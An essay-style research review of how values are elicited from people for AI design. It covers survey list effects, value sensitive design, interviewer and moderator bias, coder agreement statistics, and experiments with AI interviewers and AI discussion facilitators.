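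The average includes groups that moved in opposite directions. Of the 380 people who completed a survey at the end, 39% had been in groups that moved closer together, 36% in groups that moved apart, and 25% in groups whose agreement stayed the same. Overall, 72% said they now understood other people's perspectives better. The share was higher in groups that moved apart (about 81%) than in groups that moved closer (about 64%). If these reports are accurate, Pigmans was right to treat understanding and agreement as separate aims.

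However, the survey measured only how people felt after a day of friendly discussion. Members of brainstorming groups tend to overestimate how productive their discussions were. A better test of understanding would be to ask each participant to state an opponent's position and have the opponent judge whether the statement is accurate.

Sixteen of the groups discussed radicalisation, which one might expect to divide people more than the other topics. Their average agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and it fell in only three groups, each time by a small amount. This is some evidence that a well-run group can discuss a sensitive topic without becoming more divided. But the participants had chosen to come, and 45 of the 61 groups had worded their questions in terms of connecting people. Residents who didn't want such connection probably didn't attend.

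Pigmans's measure also can't detect the polarisation that Sunstein describes. If every member of a like-minded group became more extreme in the same direction, their rankings would become more similar and the group's score would rise. To detect this, researchers would need to give the same options to like-minded and mixed groups and see which options gained support. They would also need to have some people rank the options twice without talking, interview others, and test everyone's knowledge before and after. The juries came closest to this design, with the same options, witnesses and facilitators for both groups.

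Some newer projects replace the group with a chatbot. Van der Veek analyses 20 conversations in which a language model asks one person to reflect on their values in a decision about public safety. These conversations could help people work out what they think, with less risk of giving in to a senior colleague. But a night nurse who talks only to a chatbot doesn't hear from the patient a missed alert would harm, and hearing from such people is the main reason to deliberate in a group.

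For now, developers who run a value deliberation should publish the individual rankings and ask everyone who changed theirs to explain why. For example, one water board employee who stopped asking what was practical gave a reason that colleagues could examine and dispute. Most of the weapon experts didn't think they had changed their rankings, so there is little reason to trust their second rankings more than their first.

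## What a pre-set list of values does to the answers

In a survey experiment published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. Among people who chose from a list, 61.5% picked "To think for themselves", but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words said anything that the researchers could assign to that category.

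People may have chosen "to think for themselves" because it was on the list. It sounds admirable, and someone who would never have come up with it can easily agree to it. If so, when developers hand nurses a card with "fairness" on it, the nurses will say they value fairness, whatever they cared about before. Or people may have left the value out of their answers to the open question because they take it for granted. A parent may consider independent thinking so obviously important that schooling or good manners come to mind first. Likewise, a nurse describing what she wants from a warning system may not mention that it should treat patients of every race alike, because she assumes it will.

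Each explanation may be right for some people, and the two percentages don't show which. An interviewer has a better chance of finding out by asking a nurse who picked fairness from a list to describe an alert that would be unfair. If she can't think of one, she may well have got the value from the list, but if she describes one at once, the list probably just reminded her of a value she already held.

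### What people say with and without a list

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser in more detail. People said what they would most prefer in a job, either by choosing from a card with five answers or in their own words.

| Answer on the card | Chose it from the card | Gave a comparable answer without the card |
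|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat fewer |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |

Nearly 60% of the answers that people gave in their own words fitted none of the five categories. Many people wanted pleasant work, certain working conditions or a job they liked. But when people had a card listing the categories, all but 1% of their answers were on it. Few participants are therefore likely to use a blank line at the bottom of a printed list of values.

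Some of the gap comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. For example, they matched "accomplishment" with answers about stimulating work, which isn't quite the same thing. Schuman and Presser therefore wrote a new list, based on the answers people had given without a list, and repeated the experiment twice. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers.

A list of plausible values may do more harm than a list of implausible ones. In an experiment described in *Questions in a Research Setting*, people who saw unlikely options gave their own answers more often than people who saw likely ones. Children were more inclined than adults to pick from the options, however unlikely they were. A nurse choosing values for hospital software would notice if the list contained only profit and national pride, but she is less likely to notice if a list of a dozen sensible values omits the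 one she cares about.

People also choose answers when they have no opinion. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of people took a position. The share fell to 10% or less when "no opinion" was an option. A participant can likewise tick "solidarity" without any idea of what it would require of an AI system, so a list of values should also offer "I have no view on this".

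None of this shows that open questions are better in general. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes Schuman and Presser's conclusion that their results don't strongly support the superiority of open questions, and their warning that the wording of an open question can restrict the answers too. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately. Schuman and Presser still thought giving up open questions would be a serious mistake, partly because asking "why" after somebody has chosen from a list helps to explain the choice.

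Critics of open questions suspect that they partly measure how well people express themselves. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answers such questions in political surveys, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) reports an experiment and concludes that open answers, on balance, reflect what is important to people. But naming a value is harder than saying what one thinks of a politician, and participants in the COPD workshop found it difficult. Open questions should therefore ask what the software may and may not do, and people should be asked to name values later.

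The timing of an open question also affects the answers. Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, examined why people didn't vote in the 2013 German election. To test whether the reasons people gave were real or merely excuses, they compared them with the same people's answers to fixed questions about politics. The two were related, more strongly in a survey after the election than in one before it. Before the election, 30.4% of those who didn't plan to vote blamed selfish parties and politicians, and 10.0% mentioned circumstances such as illness or lack of time. Among nonvoters interviewed afterwards, the figures were 10.5% and 26.5%.

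That is unsurprising, since nobody knows in July that they will be ill in September. Similarly, nurses who describe their concerns before a hospital installs a warning system may talk about principles, and only later about being called away from a patient in the middle of a dressing change. A list of values can't replace experience that people don't yet have, so developers should ask again after the installation.

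### The dispute over value sensitive design's list

The best-known list in this field comes from value sensitive design and names twelve values: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability (whether everyone can use the system), trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. A thirteen-value version by Friedman and colleagues adds courtesy.

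Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 that designers who start with a pre-set list of values tend to look for those values in what people say and do, and may overlook the ones people live by. They wanted designers to start with the people concerned and settle on concepts afterwards.

For example, some participants in the Dutch water board's deliberation appealed to "Gaia". An analyst working from the list could easily have filed this under environmental sustainability. That label would be reasonable, but it would hide what the participants were arguing about, because a person can want clean rivers without believing that the earth is alive.

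Alan Borning, who had helped develop value sensitive design, and Michael Muller made four proposals in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). They wanted the approach to tone down its position on universal values, and they asked anyone who publishes a list of values to explain the context it came from. They also wanted publications to give more room to participants' own voices, and researchers to make clearer when they are speaking for themselves. Designers can still use lists under these proposals, which mainly keep readers from mistaking what certain researchers found important in certain projects for an inventory of what all human beings care about.

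The argument for using a list is that it prevents omissions. A ward's nurses, doctors and patients could discuss a warning system for two hours without mentioning the electricity it uses, because the people affected by that aren't in the room. If environmental sustainability is on the list, somebody at least has to say why it doesn't matter here. Designers who refuse to use a list still have expectations about what people will say, and a written list has the advantage that others can criticise it.

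This is a good argument for having a list but a weaker one for relying on it, because a team that has discussed all twelve values may believe it has finished even if the list is incomplete. The autonomous weapon experts found about ten values missing from their list of sixteen. Le Dantec and colleagues' objection is most serious when participants see the list before they have said anything. If the interviewer waits until the end to show the list and asks only about values nobody has mentioned, it is much less likely to keep participants from raising values of their own.

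### Showing the list early or late

The best available test of this idea concerns explanations rather than values. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) studied what employees of a large German IT consulting company wanted explained about their personnel management software. An employee might want to know, for example, why the software rejected a holiday request. The need for an explanation can reflect a value such as fairness, but it can also come from a confusing button.

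The study used two focus groups of six people each, 18 interviews and an online survey with 188 usable responses. Participants saw a taxonomy of types of explanation need, with examples, instead of a list of values. The types included interaction with the software, the system's behaviour, privacy and security, knowledge of the subject area, and the user interface. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the taxonomy before they named any needs. The other focus group and the other nine interviewees named needs first, answered some questions, then saw the taxonomy and added more needs. The survey used only this second procedure.

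An engineer sorted the answers and counted each distinct need once. The last column of the table gives the number of these needs per hour spent by participants and interviewers or moderators.

| Method | Taxonomy | People | Distinct needs | Per person | Per hour of everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | None | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | Late | The same 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
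| Interviews | Early | 9 others | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Focus group | None | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | Late | The same 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Focus group | Early | 6 others | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Survey | None | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Survey | Late | The same 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Klünder recommends asking an open question first and introducing the taxonomy afterwards, because this produced the largest number of distinct needs per person. But the counts from after people saw the taxonomy include everything they had said before, plus whatever they added in the extra time. These counts could not have been lower than the ones without a taxonomy, even if the taxonomy had been useless. To find out whether it helped, Klünder would have needed a comparison group that answered the open question a second time without seeing the taxonomy.

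Comparing the late interviews with the early ones is more informative, because both groups saw the taxonomy. The late group named about 27% more needs per person. The study's main table gives a time on task of about 20 minutes for both groups, but elsewhere the paper reports average interview lengths of just under 12 minutes for the early group and just under 16 for the late one. If the interview lengths are right, participants named slightly less than one need per minute whether they saw the taxonomy early, late or not at all, and the late group named more needs only because they talked for longer.

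Even with equal time, nine people per group are too few for much confidence. One late interview lasted 33 minutes and another only eight, so a few talkative employees could account for the difference. Klünder ran no statistical tests and did not systematically document how the interviewers and moderators behaved. The focus groups add little evidence, because there was only one for each procedure and only one group's members knew each other well.

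The taxonomy did prompt interviewees to raise a subject they had overlooked. The nine in the late group, who began without it, named no security and privacy needs at first, then named three after seeing it. The early group also named three. This is modest evidence for the defence of lists, and it involves a concern that developers should not miss. But these were only three of the 37 needs that the late group added. Thirteen were about the subject area, already the largest category, and seven were about the user interface. So the taxonomy, or the invitation to continue, mostly led people to say more about subjects they had already raised.

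Identifying more needs is not necessarily better. Klünder mentions the "why-not mentality", in which people say yes whenever someone asks if they would like an explanation, because they lose nothing by saying yes. But explanations can make software harder to use and add to users' mental effort. The same problem can arise with values. Hardly anyone who sees "transparency" on a card will say that it doesn't matter, so a developer who counts the yeses will end up with a system that is supposed to respect every value on the list.

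The last column shows that interviews without the taxonomy produced the most distinct needs per hour, although the paper's text reports the highest rate for the early-taxonomy interviews. A developer with little time might therefore do better to interview more people with open questions than to take each of them through a list. With more time, asking open questions first and using the list second is still the sensible order. It doesn't reduce the number of needs found, and analysts can see which answers came before the list and which came after.

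### One list for several groups

Fixed lists make it easier to compare groups. If nurses talk about calm and engineers talk about robustness, it is hard to tell whether they disagree, but researchers can at least compare their choices when both groups choose from the same values.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, did this with a sample of 743 people that matched the US population on several characteristics, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 people who work on AI. After removing participants who failed more than one attention check, they analysed 516, 607 and 140 responses from the three groups respectively.

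They took most of their twelve values from published AI ethics guidelines and added performance because AI researchers care so much about it. They tested the wording in four pilot studies and replaced "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", which people didn't understand well, with "safety" and "social good". Participants first chose the five values they considered most important for AI in general. Next, they rated values for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a clinic's patients have a disease. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values the developers should put first.

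In the sample that resembled the US population, 76% chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. If people had picked at random, about 42% would have chosen each value. AI practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also tended to rate the values as less important in the particular cases.

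The third task produced direct answers about trade-offs, which interviews often lack. All three groups put safety before autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy before performance. Participants were divided on fairness versus performance, and the result depended on the system. They preferred performance for the clinic and for film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising. A developer who had asked only about AI in general would have missed these differences between systems.

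*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) provides further evidence that general questions are the weaker part of such surveys. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values and marked which values mattered in concrete situations. The two sets of priorities matched only weakly. On law, rights and social justice, conformity received more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153), but on personal life choices it received much less (0.115 against 0.361). Since the names of the values were the same throughout, the problem lies less in using a list than in asking people to apply it without a specific situation in mind.

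It is harder to establish whether the groups in Jakesch and colleagues' survey meant the same things by the same words. The survey describes a fair system as one that treats all people equally and works equally well for everyone. Somebody who thinks it fair to give the sickest patient the most attention might hesitate to accept that description. In the first task, participants saw a description only if they moved the cursor over the value, so some may have relied on the word alone. AI practitioners often know "fairness" as a technical term, which could explain part of their preference for it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) criticizes AI guidelines for too often describing values in non-specific language, and a list based on guidelines will share that weakness unless the researchers define the values more precisely.

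A list can affect the differences found between groups as well as the percentages, though survey researchers often assume that it affects every group in much the same way and so leaves the differences sound. In the experiment on jobs, Kalton and Schuman report that men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words. The difference may be real, with the open answers too scattered to show it, or the list may have created it. Jakesch and colleagues' finding about practitioners needs the same caution. They also recruited most of the practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which is another reason for caution.

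Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore how groups interpret the values or which other values some groups might have wanted to include. They had dropped trust, for example, because it seemed too general and overlapped with transparency and accountability. Yet trust came up in all the groups that Hille and colleagues interviewed about health sensors. Patients and staff meant different things by it, which supports the decision to drop it, but only interviews could show this difference. Jakesch and colleagues recommend interviews or focus groups alongside their survey. It would be better to hold some before fixing the list, while the answers can still change it.

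### Lists made from people's own words

*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) proposes building a separate list of values for each subject from what people have already written about it. The method, Axies, starts with a large collection of opinions. One list used opinions from a Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, which had produced about 60,000. One participant who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again wrote that loneliness and isolation kill more people than the virus.

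Three annotators each read some of the 60,000 opinions, one at a time, and name the values they find. There are too many opinions to read them all, so software chooses which one each annotator reads next. It picks the opinion that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values that the annotator has already named. This keeps annotators from reading the same complaint repeatedly. The three then merge their lists and give each value a name, some keywords and a short definition. "Mental health", for instance, has the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress.

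Two groups of three annotators made lists of values for the COVID-19 measures and for energy policy. Liscio and colleagues then had two policy experts and 72 crowdworkers compare these lists with Schwartz's general values. The new lists were more specific to the subject and better suited to labelling the values in people's opinions. They were also consistent between the two groups, which suggests that they don't depend much on who draws them up.

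Developers and officials can more easily use answers about values specific to a decision than answers about general values. If residents say whether they care more about preserving the landscape or about energy independence, an official can use the answer when deciding about wind turbines. If they say that they rank security above self-direction, the official still has to guess what that means for the turbines.

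This answers part of Le Dantec and colleagues' objection, because discovery comes before the list. But the people who wrote the opinions had been choosing among policies that the organisers had selected, so values that no policy touched on were less likely to appear. A list based on people's own words also doesn't contain everything the next person would say. Schuman and Presser found that their improved list of job preferences covered only 58% of the open answers. And a list made for COVID-19 measures can't show how the same people's values differ when the subject is energy, a comparison that a general list makes possible.

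### Questions from moral philosophy

Organisers can also prompt participants without naming any values. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann tested prompts based on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology. They chose this approach out of concern that companies' lists of principles may be too narrow to capture how a technology affects people, and that values that emerge from a particular project may lack an ethical foundation.

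For a warning system like CHARTwatch, a utilitarian would ask what good and bad consequences the alerts could have for everyone they affect. A virtue ethicist would ask how years of working with the alerts might change a nurse's character, for example whether she would become less attentive to patients who have no alert. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rules, would ask whether the system requires anyone to break a rule they think everybody should follow, such as telling patients their prognosis when they ask for it.

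Participants can't answer these questions just by agreeing, as they could with a card that says "autonomy", so they have to describe something that could happen. The questions also direct attention to matters that people rarely raise unprompted. For example, few nurses would bring up their own character in an interview about software.

Drawing the questions from ethical theories doesn't remove the organisers' influence, because somebody still chooses the theories. On a hospital ward, a question from care ethics about who needs looking after and who will do it might bring out other answers. The theories also provide no way of deciding between the answers. If telling the family would have better consequences but would breach a duty to the patient, the developers still have to decide which matters more. Participants may also ignore what they find, as those in Bednar's dissertation largely did.

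Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, apply this interest in ethics to companies' innovation planning, which often relies on product roadmaps that set out which technologies will become relevant. A company that starts from a roadmap has already decided what to build, so the values its staff then name can only modify the product. If the company asks about consequences early enough, it can also conclude that it shouldn't build the product, an option that no list of values contains.

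## How facilitators and analysts influence the result

Two interviewers can get different answers even when they use the same list of values, or no list. *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, a review of survey research, covers how interviewers influence who takes part, what people answer and how the answers are processed. A group's facilitator also decides who speaks and what goes on the board. The table gives examples for a warning system like CHARTwatch. Its last column is inferred from how the methods work, not from experiments.

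| Stage | What could change the result | Most exposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and framing | The organisers invite nurses who like new technology, or introduce the software as a way to save lives | All three, especially value deliberation, which depends on one scenario |
| Question order | The facilitator talks about missed deaths just before asking how many false alerts are acceptable | Interviews and value deliberation |
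| Follow-up probes | The interviewer asks "why?" after objections but not after praise | Interviews |
| Reactions to answers | The moderator nods when a nurse defends the software | Interviews, and groups in which everyone sees the nod |
| Speaking time | The moderator lets a consultant finish but interrupts a junior nurse | Focus groups and workshops |
| Summaries on the board | The facilitator writes "safety" when a nurse has talked about being blamed | Workshops and value deliberation |
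| Coding | An analyst files a complaint about secrecy under privacy | Interviews and focus groups |

Analysts can do little to distort the secret rankings in a value deliberation, because rankings need no coding. But organisers treat the difference between the first and second rankings as the effect of discussing values. If the facilitator pushes the group in one direction between the two, organisers will attribute any change this causes to the discussion.

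### Who asks the questions

Daikeler, Silber and colleagues (2017), in *General Interviewer Training*, explain that an interviewer's mere presence can remind people of social norms, so they underreport behaviour that others disapprove of. Guizzo-Altube and Scartascini (2024), in *Gender-based Research and Interviewer Effects*, express a similar idea in a simple model. A participant wants to be truthful but also wants to please the interviewer, and guesses the interviewer's opinion from what the interviewer is like:

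reported view = own view + γ × (view expected of the interviewer − own view)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for people who care more about pleasing the interviewer. Suppose a nurse would tolerate two false alerts for each true one, but thinks the developer interviewing her wants to hear six. If γ is 0.25, she says three. Only the nurse's guess matters in the model, so the developer may have no opinion.

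Guizzo-Altube and Scartascini also analysed surveys from 26 Latin American and Caribbean countries. People interviewed by men were 4.5 percentage points more likely than those interviewed by women to say that men make better political leaders, and over five points more likely to accept domestic violence. These were ordinary surveys, not experiments, so male and female interviewers may have differed in other ways, such as where they worked.

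Experiments in Uganda provide stronger evidence. For *Be wary of those who ask*, Di Maio and Fiala paired interviewers and respondents at random. The interviewer's identity had little effect on the answers to many questions, but it accounted for over 30% of the variation in answers about political preferences. A nurse's opinion of software that her managers have just bought is probably more like a political preference than a fact about her household, but nobody has measured interviewer effects on opinions about AI systems.

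To reduce such effects, Blythe and colleagues sent researchers from outside the hospital network to interview its staff. A common explanation of interviewer effects, that people hide their views from someone with more power, supports this choice. But a complete stranger may not be the best interviewer either. In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026) randomly assigned small business owners in Kampala to either a new interviewer or one who had surveyed them before. Among the 836 people reached, those with a familiar interviewer gave fewer socially desirable answers on sensitive subjects such as refugees and domestic violence. The difference was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, and fairly uncertain (p = 0.09 after correcting for multiple tests).

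Baseler and colleagues assume that people misreport only towards the prevailing norm, so they treat a drop in answers that match the norm as a sign of more honesty. If they are right, a hospital could hire outsiders and have them visit each participant twice. The result doesn't support using a colleague from the ward, because the familiar interviewers in Kampala had no power over anyone's job.

Using several interviewers also helps. If each interviewer questions m people, and a share ρ of the variation in the answers comes from differences between interviewers, the variance of the average answer grows by this factor:

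1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a hospital asks 40 nurses how many false alerts they would tolerate, and the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer (ρ) is 0.05. If one person does all the interviews, the variance of the average answer is 2.95 times what it would be if the answers were independent, so the 40 answers are worth about as much as 14 independent ones. If eight interviewers each see five nurses, the factor is 1.2 and the answers are worth about 33. This calculation applies to averages, not to the reasons people give. But if only one of the eight interviewers hears that staff fear blame, the team can at least ask why.

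### What the interviewer already knows

An interviewer who has worked in intensive care can ask about details that an outsider wouldn't think of. Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012) studied this in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, with students who interviewed people about software they might need. They counted specific questions, such as what happens when a reader returns a library book late, and general questions that would suit almost any system.

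In classroom simulations, interviewers who knew the subject asked 2.6 specific questions on average, and the others asked 1.7. The gap was larger when teams of students interviewed real customers (4.7 against 1.0). The number of general questions didn't differ significantly. Students also said that knowing the subject gave them a common language with the customer.

But knowledge can also make interviewers stop listening. Some students admitted to skipping questions that seemed trivial, in effect answering for the customer. Of 239 comments about the effects of knowledge, only 17 were negative, and 15 of those came from students who had the knowledge. Hadar and colleagues then interviewed five analysts with 8 to 16 years of experience, and all five agreed that knowledge can lead to a fixed point of view. One said, "I am impatient and not attentive enough when I think I know the answer." Analysts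 from consultancy firms added that it is also cheaper to repeat the previous project than to find out what a new customer needs.

The benefit is better established than the harm, because the researchers measured the questions but relied on people's own accounts of the fixed point of view. The benefit is still somewhat uncertain. In the second year of the study, all the knowledgeable interviewers in the simulation asked about university registration and all the others asked about biomedical experiments, so the topic may explain part of the difference. Asking more specific questions also doesn't prove that an interviewer learned more.

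An interviewer who used to be an intensive care nurse might hear "there are too many alerts" and write down fatigue, when the speaker is afraid of being blamed for missing one. Hadar and colleagues cite Daniel Berry's proposal that teams should include a "smart ignoramus" as well as an expert. The expert can ask about the night shift, and the ignoramus can ask what is wrong with too many alerts. Their study didn't test such pairs, but the idea would take little effort to try.

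### Moderators who take sides

The experiment closest to a value deliberation is Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), in which 107 Yale students decided by majority vote what papers and exams their course would require. The students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, discussed each question for 15 minutes in groups of four to six and then voted in secret.

In Spada and Vreeland's experiment, a graduate student moderated each group and read out three scripted statements. Spada and Vreeland decided at random whether these were neutral or supported one of the options. Moderators who took sides also nodded when students agreed with them and shook their heads when students didn't.

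With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted to write one short and one long paper instead of three short ones. When the moderator supported that option, its share was about 20 points higher. When the moderator supported three short papers, the share for that option rose by 14 points, but this result was only weakly significant, partly because 83% already favoured it. In the discussion about exams, a moderator who supported the unpopular option reduced the vote for the other option by about 20 points.

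These are large effects for three short statements. However, the moderators combined opinions, arguments and nods, so the experiment can't show whether a nod alone would change a vote. The significance tests also treat each student as a separate observation, even though students in the same group shared a moderator and influenced each other. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

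Spada and Vreeland also describe other studies that help narrow down the cause. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu attributed over a third of the variation in results to the moderators, and opinions moved towards the moderators' preferences. Farrar and others found no robust difference between groups with active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed an opinion. An active moderator may therefore do little harm, as long as the group can't tell what the moderator wants.

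All of this evidence comes from politics and a classroom. It probably applies to value deliberations about AI, because the procedure is much the same and few participants will have a firm opinion about alert thresholds. Organisers could ask facilitators to rank the options privately before the session, then publish those rankings alongside the group's. If every group moved towards its own facilitator's favourite, that would suggest the facilitators had influenced the result.

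A script can make facilitators more consistent. Spada and Vreeland found no differences between their 12 moderators beyond the positions assigned to them, and thought the script was the likely reason. But each moderator ran only two to five groups, so the researchers could easily have missed moderate differences. Nor did the script make the moderators neutral, since the statements that changed the votes were part of it. Some moderators also complained that the script paralysed them. That would be a serious problem in a value-oriented interview, where the interviewer has to respond to what the participant has just said. It would be better to script the main questions and one rule for probing, such as asking "What makes you say that?" after praise as well as after objections.

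Some of the student groups also had to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice, for at most a minute at a time. In the first discussion, this rule raised the vote for the less popular option by 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no significant effect in the second discussion, where the minority was very small. On a hospital ward, such a rule would at least ensure that the junior nurse speaks before the consultant speaks again.

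### Analysts who sort the answers

After the session, analysts decide what the answers mean. Many studies have two people code the same material and report how often they agree, but a high percentage can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose two analysts read the same 100 statements and each mark five as being about fairness, but only two statements are marked by both. They agree on 94 statements, because they both marked two and both left 92 unmarked. But they agree on only two of the eight statements that at least one of them marked.

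Researchers therefore correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both analysts had handed out their labels at random:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here the expected agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. Perfect agreement would give 1.

In real coding, raw agreement can differ widely from agreement corrected for chance. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, had two people score interview answers on five-point scales. The coders gave the same score for relevance 93% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.37 because nearly every answer got the top score. They gave the same score for specificity only 53% of the time, but alpha was 0.65. By convention, researchers look for an alpha of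 at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

A figure like the 95% consistency in Hille and colleagues' study of health sensors is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how common each label was. Discussing differences until everyone agrees, as Parsons and colleagues' coders did, is a reasonable way to produce one set of results, but it hides the disagreements, and the more senior coder may have won most of them. Analysts could publish how often they agreed before the discussion, along with the statements they disputed. The hospital could then ask the patients who made those statements what they meant before it changes the software.

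Correcting for chance doesn't rule out shared errors, since two people trained with one manual may make the same mistake.

### AI interviewers

A program that uses a language model to ask questions and follow up on the answers can interview a thousand people with the same instructions. Guven and colleagues compared such a program with two human interviewers who were trained but not experts. They randomly assigned university students to the program or a human interviewer and analysed 41 interviews about asking for help with their studies. All the students used the same text chat and knew whether their interviewer was a person.

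The interviews took about the same time, but the program asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, though with so few interviews they could have missed a difference of up to 0.75 points on the five-point scale. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports average scores of 3.8 for human interviewers and 3.5 for an AI, a difference that was also not significant. The two experiments are similar enough that they may share the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

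Guven and colleagues used a small model that is far behind the best ones of late 2026, and a better model might well ask better follow-up questions. They wrote all the main questions themselves, and the model only probed and rephrased. Even in this limited role, it repeated questions on the first day and once produced long off-topic passages, so they discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

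People may tell a program things they would hide from a person. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human about sensitive topics such as personal finances and crime. But people who feel comfortable don't necessarily disclose more. A nurse who ignores alerts, for example, may worry more about her employer reading the transcript than about the interviewer's opinion. In Guven and colleagues' experiment, only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. They may have felt freer to refuse, or they may have made less effort.

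*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive topics and for interviews where follow-up questions are not pivotal. Interviews about values often involve sensitive topics, but follow-up questions are the most important part of them.

Using one program for every interview should reduce the variation between interviewers, provided the model stays the same. Guven and colleagues ran their program on their own computers partly because companies can change a commercial model without notice. If that happened partway through a study, later participants would be interviewed by a different model.

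However, a program that interviews everyone in the same way can still be biased. If one of eight human interviewers keeps steering nurses towards efficiency, the team can notice that this person's transcripts look different. If a program does it, the bias is harder to notice because it affects all the transcripts. Follow-up questions can easily contain assumptions that steer participants. In a sample chat that Guven and colleagues show, someone says they first thought about the green transition at about 20, and the next question asks what specific event led to this, which assumes there was one. Developers could randomly assign participants to two different models, or to a model and a person, and compare the values that come out. Differences would show that the interviewer affects the results, although two models could share a bias that the comparison would miss.

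### AI mediators and summaries

A program can also summarise what people in a group have said and suggest what to discuss next. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this with real money. In their larger experiment, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide donations among charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, one without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as hasty agreement and asked questions.

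The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they seem to have changed some decisions. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising AI and 5.5 points lower with the other AI than without a facilitator. Based on the transcripts, the researchers think the AIs made the splits participants had proposed, including unusual ones, look like serious options by repeating them.

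Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They hadn't predicted which charities would gain or lose. They also had no human facilitators for comparison, so people who summarise may have the same effect. But the explanation is plausible, and a better model wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. If a nurse says ten false alerts per true one would be fine and the facilitator writes "10" on the board, the others may start to bargain from that number.

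Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. Yet people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as without it, and groups sent slightly fewer messages (about 14 instead of 15). Participants also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result. Satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that a facilitator was fair.

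Written summaries can also leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models that summarised large sets of opinions. When 1,000 people gave their views on tariffs, the summaries represented those who thought they held a minority opinion less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the topic was how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. These gaps are small, and the scores come from another model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), but the gaps went in the same direction for every model.

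*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found biases by speaking order, language and party in AI summaries of European Parliament debates. Speakers of languages with less training data were represented less well, even when the model worked from official translations. A hospital that summarises interviews with patients in several languages could have the same problem. In a workshop of ten people, though, an organiser can check by hand whether the summary includes each of them.

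Participants can also check how their views are summarised. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers tested on political questions, writes a group statement from people's opinions and revises it after they criticise it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants approved of the revised statements more, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. Whether this is a fault depends on who the minority is. In a group of two patients and eight staff, extra weight for the patients may be fair, but the organisers should decide that openly rather than leave it to the software.

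Asking a group whether it approves of a summary is also a weak check, because someone who feels alone in their opinion may not object. Organisers could ask each person privately what is missing or wrong. In a value deliberation, they should do this before the second ranking, while a correction can still affect the result.

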